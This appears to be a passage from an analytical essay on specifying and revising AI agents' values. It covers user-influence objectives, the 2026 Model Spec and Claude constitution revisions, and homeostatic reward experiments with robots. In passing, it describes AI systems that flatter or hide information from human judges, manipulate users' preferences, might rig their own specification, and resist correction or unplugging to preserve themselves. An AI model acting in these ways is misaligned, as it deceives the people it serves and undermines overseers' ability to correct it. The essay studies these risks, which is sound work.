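| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Can lock people in, or make them miserable like Derek |
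| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Can't improve on that course, and can still allow influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each step, provided they develop as they would have without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Those at the current step, with no thought for later ones | Still allows quick influence, and makes the agent less capable |
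| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Someone must choose it, and it can still favour influence |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Real-time and initial reward resemble the hedonistic and realistic agents, except that the values belong to someone else. Final reward is similar to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. An answer can win by flattering the judges or hiding information from them. Myopic reward fails on clickbait, which gets more clicks today but erodes the user's trust. A longer horizon would account for that lost trust, but would also give a system like Bob's time to gain from converting him.

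ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. A policy $\pi$ qualifies only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward under $R_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of never acting. The agent picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy can improve on for one $\theta$ without doing worse for another. This allows influence that every version of the person would welcome. But Bob's two selves disagree about everything the system can do, so only inaction qualifies for him. A therapy or teaching program could face the same problem whenever someone starts out opposed to changing.

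Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows every $R_\theta$ and how its actions change $\theta$, so more data about Bob would not settle the matter. They also point out that the same numbers can describe influence that most people would approve of. If Bob at first hated mathematics lessons and later loved them, few would object to a system that kept teaching him. The two cases are mathematically identical, so distinguishing them requires a judgement about which changes are legitimate.

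The small examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it does. Carroll and colleagues' model also can't directly represent a wish about one's own preferences, such as Bob's wish not to become a person who believes in conspiracies. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends whose wishes change without having a theory of how to do it.

### How developers amend written specifications

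Developers of language models already revise value specifications regularly. Alongside reward models, the largest companies write long documents in ordinary language that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model Claude. Both published major revisions in 2026.

OpenAI published its revised Model Spec on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company revised it because models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement where their instructions don't address a situation. The new text groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on how a model should use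 context such as earlier conversations, and dropped much of the detailed advice on style. An earlier revision, described in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had separate sections on conversational tone and formatting.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI policy, compared the old and new texts line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The removed sections included instructions for the model to love humanity and to be curious, and Mowshowitz regards their removal as more than a matter of style.

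The Model Spec also determines who can override which of its rules. Root-level rules come only from the document itself, so neither developers nor users can override them. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, and even an implicit preference can override guidelines. The revision moved the rule about controlling and reporting side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now formally override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, but reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

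A new section requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report any disagreement with people's decisions. A realistic agent with a wrong goal does the opposite. Only testing can show whether a model trained on the section would accept a correction it disagreed with.

According to another new passage, the model should consider what a user might want after reflection, such as not sending an angry email, but should not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. In Alice's case, an assistant that followed this advice might remind her of her earlier request and then order the fast food if she insisted. The final choice would be hers, but the reminder is a form of influence, and the assistant would choose how to word it.

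Anthropic replaced its 2023 constitution for Claude with a new one in January 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that one reason was that Claude had struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), the new text explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them at length. It keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

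Both companies therefore revised their texts partly because specific instructions had failed to cover unforeseen cases. Rutkowska made a similar complaint about Darwin III's narrow values. The companies responded by stating broader values and relying on the model's judgement, which brings back the trade-off between specific and general values that Pfeifer and Scheier described. A broad value such as care is harder to check than a rule against a particular act, because two readers can disagree about whether an answer shows it.

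### How an amendment reaches the model

Changing a sentence in such a document does not by itself change a trained model. Anthropic uses its constitution to create artificial training examples and to rank possible responses, according to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*. Claude itself writes many of the examples, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* explains. An amendment thus passes through several steps:

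1. The company's staff change the text.
2. A model reads the text and produces examples or rankings that fit it.
3. Engineers train the next model on these.
4. People check how far the new model's behaviour matches the text.

OpenAI's current models do not yet fully meet the new Model Spec, and the company is exploring new training methods, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. Similarly, the vacuum maker's amended reward function changes a robot's behaviour only after further learning or planning.

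The second step can also change the specification when nobody has edited the text. A new model may apply the word "harm" more broadly than its predecessor and produce different examples from the same sentence, which changes the values that reach training. A company that compared only successive versions of its text would miss this change. The same problem arises with a reward function whose input changes when engineers retrain the network.

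### Who should revise?

If the agent revises its own values, it may choose easy ones or protect bad ones. Users know their own wishes best, but the agent talks to them all day and can influence them. Developers are harder for a single agent to influence and can see how thousands of users fare, but they have interests of their own. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its three main goals. Carroll and colleagues warn that economic pressure on developers will often conflict with what is good for users.

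Models have also begun to take part in revision. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors, so existing models have some influence over the standard that later ones train on. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a model would have a reason to rig the text only if its own reward depended on the outcome, for example if it expected engineers to score it under the new edition. The risk is probably small while people decide what goes into the text, but it would grow if models both wrote and judged the amendments.

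Some commentators want a check from outside the companies. An article from the University of Oxford on Claude's constitution argues for effective normative backstops and points to growing interest in international human rights standards for AI. An outside body would be harder for the agent or its maker to influence. It would also be slower, which is a problem when a fault, such as a robot swallowing earrings, needs an amendment within a week.

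A reasonable division lets users adjust values that mainly affect themselves, as the Model Spec's levels do, and leaves the rest to people whose judgement the agent has little chance to influence. Any such division is itself a rule that someone has to write before the agent acts.

### A rule for changing the rules

A fixed rule about who may revise the reward protects against unwanted changes. If the robot vacuum accepts a new reward function only from its manufacturer, neither a visiting child nor the robot can make the reward easier to earn. The manufacturer can still correct mistakes in the reward during the robot's lifetime. Designers also have less to get right in advance, because specifying who may revise the reward is easier than specifying every revision that might be needed.

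But the original objection now applies to the rule. The robot can recognise an amendment only through its sensors and its model of the world. Suppose it takes instructions from Ben and identifies him by his voice. If an owner replaces its microphones, it may mistake the television for Ben. Armstrong and colleagues admit that their own remedy has the same problem. A rule that refers to asking a parent must define "asking" and "parent", and they leave this unsolved.

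Designers could also make the rule for revising values revisable, but they would then need another rule for who may change it, and so on. If the series stops, the last rule is fixed and could fail when perception changes. If it never stops, or if the agent can influence the last rule, the agent may be able to manipulate the whole system of rules. Anthropic stops the series with *Claude's Constitution*, which it treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude and can itself replace.

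Some stopping points are much more reliable than others. A manufacturer can sign its updates with a secret digital key, and the robot can verify the signature by arithmetic. A new camera or microphone doesn't affect that check, just as crossed sensor wires didn't affect the pressure plate. But a signature shows only who sent an amendment. The robot would accept a foolish update from its maker as readily as a wise one, and anyone who stole the key could make it do anything. The more a rule is meant to guarantee that amendments are good, the more it has to refer to things like informed consent or a person's considered wishes, which are hard to define in terms of any sensor or model.

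How soon a fixed rule fails also depends on how many new things the agent will meet. In the dialogue *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, one speaker argues that agents keep encountering new kinds of things they have no attitude towards yet, so a theory of agents should treat changes of value as normal. The same speaker concedes that a particular agent might at some point have all the concepts it will ever need. A robot vacuum may well be such an agent, since flats contain much the same things from year to year. An assistant that helps with law, medicine and people's private lives will keep meeting cases that its rule-writers had no words for, including new ways for people to say what they want.

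## Can an agent's values come from its own needs?

Any rule for revising an agent's values relies on some standard that the rule doesn't revise, and usually a person wrote that standard. Enactivists suggest that it could come from the agent's own needs instead. Food is good for a mouse because the mouse dies without it, even though nobody has written that down. If a robot had needs of this kind, they might provide a standard that stays correct when the robot's sensors change.

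### Value as an effect on staying alive

Di Paolo and colleagues define value as the extent to which a situation affects the survival of a process that keeps itself going and is precarious, meaning that it would stop without constant activity. The process must also create an identity, which here means a unit distinct from its surroundings. Their main example is the living cell, a network of chemical reactions that continually rebuilds its own parts and the boundary around them. A situation is good for the cell if it helps this network continue and bad if it endangers the network.

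A robot vacuum is not precarious in this sense. It can spend a year in a cupboard and still be the same robot when someone charges it, and nothing it does helps produce its wheels or casing. By this definition, dirt is neither good nor bad for the robot, whatever value its reward function assigns to dirt.

An organism can survive a disturbance just by being robust, without assessing anything. Di Paolo and colleagues say that to assess its situation, it must also monitor its own state, detect when it is nearing the limit of what it can survive, and counteract this. Some organisms respond only by changing their internal organisation. A bacterium that swims towards higher concentrations of sugar also changes its relation to its surroundings, which makes it an agent in the most basic sense.

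But a bacterium may also swim towards saccharine, which does not feed it. The faulty detector doesn't change what is good for the bacterium, just as a built-in value that favours poison doesn't change what is good for the mutant. Under the enactive definition, the standard for what is good stays the same even if the agent's perception changes. But a robot can act only on what it detects, so an engineer would have to build the detector too.

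### Values that do not serve survival

People value many things that don't keep them alive, and Di Paolo and colleagues leave open where such values come from. They may come from self-sustaining processes that generate values alongside metabolism. The biologist Francisco Varela, a founder of enactivism, studied the immune and nervous systems as self-sustaining processes, and thought that language and social life might create further identities. Such processes might also exist without a living body, but then it is unclear for whom or what anything would be valuable.

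Values from different processes can conflict. In an autoimmune disease, the immune system attacks the body it belongs to. Metabolism may explain why a smoker craves cigarettes, but smoking isn't necessary for survival as breathing is. Di Paolo and colleagues therefore reject the view they attribute to Varela's co-author Andreas Weber, that all of an organism's values ultimately derive from metabolism. They count the question of how different values combine into a single self among the theory's unsolved problems. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (2010), Di Paolo considers whether habits might be self-sustaining identities of a higher kind.

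The answer determines whether the theory applies to robots. An ordinary robot has no metabolism, so if all values depend on metabolism, it has no values of its own. If a habit is enough to give an agent values, a robot could have them, but they might be bad for its owner, as a smoking habit is bad for the smoker's lungs.

### A robot that recovered from swapped sensors

One experiment comes close to testing whether an internal need can guide an agent through a change of sensors. It builds on the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's theory that an animal has to keep certain variables, such as blood oxygen, within limits. In his account, when a variable leaves its limits, the animal's organisation changes until the variable returns.

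In *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), Di Paolo applied this idea to the neurons of a simulated robot. Each neuron has a target range for its activity, and its connections change only while its activity is outside that range.

Di Paolo used an evolutionary algorithm to produce robots that approached a series of lights while keeping their neurons in range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, which had never happened during evolution. At first the robots could no longer find the lights. In most cases this failure pushed neurons out of range, so their connections began to change. After long periods of failure, the robots adapted and approached the lights again. They also eventually recovered from large changes to the strength of their sensor and motor signals.

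Di Paolo and colleagues regard the network's stability as a minimal self-maintaining identity. Evolution had linked this stability to approaching lights, so a robot that lost the light also tended to lose its stability. On their reading, light has positive value for the robot, although no part of the robot contains the instruction "light is good". The meaning of each sensor's signal can therefore change while the value of light stays the same.

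The experiment is evidence for the enactive view because the robots recovered from a change that nobody had prepared them for. It also avoids one cause of the failure in Rohde and Di Paolo's light seeker, where selection maximized a value signal. Here the network only has to stay within a range, and the search stops once it does.

But the target range is still an indirect sign of success, because the mechanism doesn't check whether the robot has reached a light. If a robot loses the light while its neurons stay in range, its connections won't change and it won't recover. A robot could also settle into some other behaviour that keeps its neurons in range. Evolution had selected against such behaviour, but only in the original conditions.

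Reversing the motors as well would probably not have harmed a robot with a symmetrical body. It would have become a mirror image of the original and approached each light from the other side. The corridor agent, however, failed when its sensors and motors were both mirrored, because its designer wanted it at one particular end.

### How long recovery took in a later version

Santos, Husbands and Froese (2010), in *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, built a variant with only three neurons, two light sensors and two motors. Each connection between neurons follows one of four rules, and evolution chooses which. Under one of them, the strength $w_{ji}$ of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ changes by

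$$\Delta w_{ji} = \delta\,\eta_{ji}\,p_i\,z_j\,z_i$$

where $z_j$ and $z_i$ are the outputs of the two neurons, $\eta_{ji}$ is a rate set by evolution, and $\delta$ keeps the connection within bounds. The factor $p_i$ makes the rule homeostatic. It is zero as long as neuron $i$'s activation, minus a constant called its bias, lies between −2 and 2, so the connection changes only when the neuron is out of range.

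Santos and colleagues swapped the sensors every 250 seconds of simulated time, both during evolution and in the final tests. The agent alternated between normal and swapped vision, like a person in an earlier experiment who alternately wore and removed distorting spectacles. The researchers ran the best evolved agent 10,000 times. With normal vision, it approached the lights almost perfectly throughout its life, but after the first swap it mostly turned on the spot.

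The agent's performance with swapped vision then rose steadily from near zero over the first 10,000 seconds, about half of them with swapped vision. The agent improved before its neurons were back in range. By the end, it approached the light with normal or swapped vision, and swapping the sensors no longer made its neurons unstable. Adapting to swapped vision had also changed how the network worked under normal vision, although the agent behaved much the same.

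These figures don't show how quickly an unprepared robot would recover. In the first half of the agent's life, the score rewarded it for being unstable and failing to reach the light when its sensors were swapped, and in the second half for stability and success. Evolution thus selected directly for a link between unfamiliar vision and unstable neurons, as well as for recovery. In Di Paolo's original experiment, the score rewarded only success and stability with normal vision. That makes its recoveries more impressive, but also helps explain why the swap didn't always trigger a change.

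### Reward as the reduction of a need

Needs can also enter a reinforcement-learning agent through its reward function. In 2014, the neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed homeostatic reinforcement learning, in which an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. Let $h_i$ be the level of some internal quantity, such as water or blood sugar, and $h_i^*$ its set point, or ideal level. The agent's drive measures how far all these quantities are from their set points:

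$$D(h) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

The numbers $n$ and $m$ determine how strongly large deviations count and how different needs combine. If an outcome changes the levels from $h$ to $h'$, the reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r = D(h) - D(h')$$

With a single need and $n = m = 1$, the drive is the distance from the set point. Suppose the set point is 10 and a meal adds 2. The table shows the reward for this meal in different circumstances, including when the internal sensor reads 5 too high.

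| True level before the meal | Sensor reading before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, accurate sensor | 6, then 8 | 4, then 2 | 2 |
| 9, accurate sensor | 9, then 11 | 1, then 1 | 0 |
| 10, accurate sensor | 10, then 12 | 0, then 2 | −2 |
| 6, sensor reads 5 too high | 11, then 13 | 1, then 3 | −2 |

In the first three rows, the formula stays the same but the value of food depends on how hungry the agent is, so the designer doesn't need a separate reward for every condition. Choosing $n = 2$ and $m = 1$ makes food worth even more to a very hungry agent. The reward for the meal is then 12 at level 6 and 4 at level 8.

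In the last row, the agent needs food but receives a penalty for eating. It will learn to keep its sensor reading at the ideal level of 10, which means a true level of 5. If it cannot survive for long below 6, it will starve.

A new camera would not have this effect. The agent might have to relearn what food looks like, but a meal would still change the internal level by the same amount, so the reward would remain correct. Homeostatic rewards are therefore robust to changes in how an agent perceives the outside world, as the corridor's plate reward was, but vulnerable to changes in how it perceives its own body. Real animals have a further difficulty because digestion takes time, and Keramati and Gutkin assume that an animal estimates a meal's effect from its taste and smell. A sweetener without calories can then be rewarding, much as it attracts the bacterium.

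### Why a well-fed agent may not mind dying

Keramati and Gutkin also proved that an agent of this kind maximises its reward by keeping its body stable. If $D_k$ is the drive at step $k$ and the agent's life never ends, its discounted return is

$$\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k (D_k - D_{k+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{k \ge 1} \gamma^{k-1} D_k$$

The agent cannot change its starting drive $D_0$, so the best policy keeps later drives small. Without discounting, the rewards would add up to the difference between the first and last drives, regardless of how hungry the agent had been in between.

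The result changes if the agent can die. When death ends the episode at step $T$ and no later reward counts, the agent's return is the same as if its drive had stayed at $D_T$ forever. Dying of hunger is therefore as bad as permanent starvation. An agent that dies right after a fully satisfying meal does as well as one that stays satisfied forever, and better than one that lives on and gets hungry again.

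Designers can prevent this by adding a large penalty for death, but that penalty is another value they have to specify, like the ones Kobayashi needed for the falling pendulum. Survival matters in this reward function only as a means of avoiding hunger, which reverses the enactive theory's claim that hunger matters because of survival.

Cos, Cañamero and colleagues built survival more directly into a similar agent in *Hedonic Value*. The agent's nutrition and stamina fall unless it eats and rests, and its restlessness rises over time. Each of these variables has a set point and an acceptable range. If nutrition or stamina leaves its range, the agent can no longer operate. The agent starts from random internal states and has to learn sequences of behaviour that satisfy all its needs.

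The agent's reward depends on its needs and on how it perceives its surroundings, so eating has a different value when food is scarce than when it is easy to find. Cos and colleagues found that the way the agent processed rewards strongly affected how well its behaviour adapted to different environments and how stable its internal levels remained. Basing reward partly on perceived surroundings helps the agent plan for scarcity, but it brings back some of the vulnerability to errors in external sensors. For example, if a new camera fails to detect food, the agent may treat food as scarce.

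### Rewards that evolution or learning finds

Designers do not have to specify every need. Singh, Lewis and Barto, for example, used a search to find a small penalty for thirst that helped their simulated animal avoid hunger. Evolution could give real animals a dislike of thirst in the same way, because animals that drink are better at surviving and reproducing.

Damoulas, Cos-Aguilera and colleagues (2005), in *Valency for Adaptive Homeostatic Agents*, combined an evolutionary search for values with learning during the agent's life. They assumed that genes can't fully specify behaviour, and that inherited judgements of good and bad help to shape it. In their tests, agents needed both evolution and learning to adapt to their environments. Only a small fraction of the evolved agents kept their internal levels stable, according to Cos and colleagues, so evolving values doesn't guarantee that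 they will work.

Zheng and colleagues took a more direct approach in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, published in 2020. Their method trains a neural network to produce rewards for an agent:

1. A new agent starts with no skills and learns from the network's rewards for a whole simulated lifetime.
2. The researchers' own score measures how well the agent did over that lifetime.
3. The method adjusts the reward network so that the next agent's lifetime score should be higher.
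4. The cycle repeats over many lifetimes, with a new agent each time.

The trained reward network also worked for agents that moved differently from those it had been trained with. In one test, the researchers reversed the movement commands, so that "left" moved the agent right and "up" moved it down. In another, they added diagonal moves. New agents could still learn from the rewards, because the rewards depended on what happened in the world and each agent could learn for itself how to make it happen. A policy learned for the old commands doesn't have this advantage. Edelman's built-in values had the same advantage over built-in movements.

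Zheng and colleagues also tested the method in a world where the worth of objects changed during the agent's life. The same kind of change had occurred in earlier lifetimes, so the reward network learned to prepare the agent for it by encouraging renewed exploration.

These tests changed what the agents' actions did and what the objects were worth, but the reward network still received the kind of input it had trained on. If that input came from a camera and someone replaced the camera, the network might misjudge the new images, as other trained reward models do. More training could correct this, but only if the new camera did not affect the lifetime score used for training. An evolved reward has the same limitation, because evolution adjusts values between generations and cannot repair them for an animal whose senses change during its life.

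### Who chooses the needs?

In each of these systems, something remains fixed while the agent adapts.

| System | What adapts | What people or evolution fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Di Paolo's light seeker | Connections between neurons | The neurons' target range and the score used in evolution |
| Homeostatic reinforcement learning | Policy and value function | Set points, drive formula and internal sensors |
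| Agent of Cos and colleagues | Choice of behaviour, and the value of each outcome | The three needs, their set points and their ranges |
| Learned rewards of Zheng and colleagues | Policy within a lifetime, reward network between lifetimes | The lifetime score |

Even an agent that its designer calls enactive can have values set by the designer. *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Hadfi, 2018) compares a standard reinforcement-learning agent with one that learns sequences of interactions, such as stepping forward after a turn. Both look for food in a small maze. The standard agent earns 5 for reaching food and loses 9 for hitting an obstacle. The enactive agent has no reward for reaching food. It earns 10 for a successful step, and loses 1 for a failed step and 0.3 for a turn.

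The enactive agent learned to bump into walls less often. When both agents could look only two steps ahead, it also gathered more than twice as much food as the standard agent, but its results got worse when it used longer sequences. Hadfi calls the rewards intrinsic because they belong to the agent's interactions rather than to places in the maze. But this is ordinary reward design with a different input to the reward function. Hadfi chose the numerical rewards, and explains that programming such an agent means finding the motivations that produce the desired behaviour.

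Fixed needs can still be better than a fixed list of good things. A set point for energy remains useful when the agent moves to a place with different food, and it lets the agent discover new kinds of food. But the set point can become wrong. If someone replaces a robot's battery with one that lasts longest when kept half full, a set point of 100 per cent will slowly damage the new battery.

### An agent's needs and its owner's wishes

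If a robot vacuum had a real need for electricity, the easiest way to meet it would be to stay in the dock, which would leave the floor dirty. Unlike an ordinary vacuum, the robot would also have a reason to stop its owner from unplugging the dock.

The owner could make the robot's need depend on cleaning, for instance with a dock that supplies electricity in exchange for dirt. The robot would then need dirt as a mouse needs food. But soil from a flowerpot would get it as much electricity as dust from the carpet. The amount of dirt delivered is only a proxy for a clean floor, and giving the robot a stronger reason to pursue that proxy doesn't make the proxy more accurate.

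An enactivist can reply that these examples do not involve real needs. Di Paolo and colleagues hold that a system can only follow its design, and can't make its own laws, if a designer has fully specified its identity and its own actions don't help to rebuild it, however flexibly it behaves. By that standard, neither a number labelled "energy" nor a target range for a neuron is a need. They present the light seeker only as a first step towards a model of how living things make sense of the world.

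The same reply applies to the point that an organism's set points come from evolution. Evolution explains how an animal came to have its body, but what is good for the animal now depends on the body it has. For example, the patient who came to depend on a drug acquired a new need, though no inherited set point changed.

This is a reasonable defence of the theory as an account of living things. But it also means that the robot experiments can't confirm the theory's main claim, because none of the robots has needs in the required sense. The experiments show only that an internal standard can sometimes guide an agent through a change in its outer senses.

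If engineers built a machine that met the enactive standard, its values would be its own, and the theory gives no reason to expect them to match anyone else's. A sheepdog also has its own needs and still does useful work, but only after a shepherd has trained it, and its needs don't determine which sheep it should fetch.
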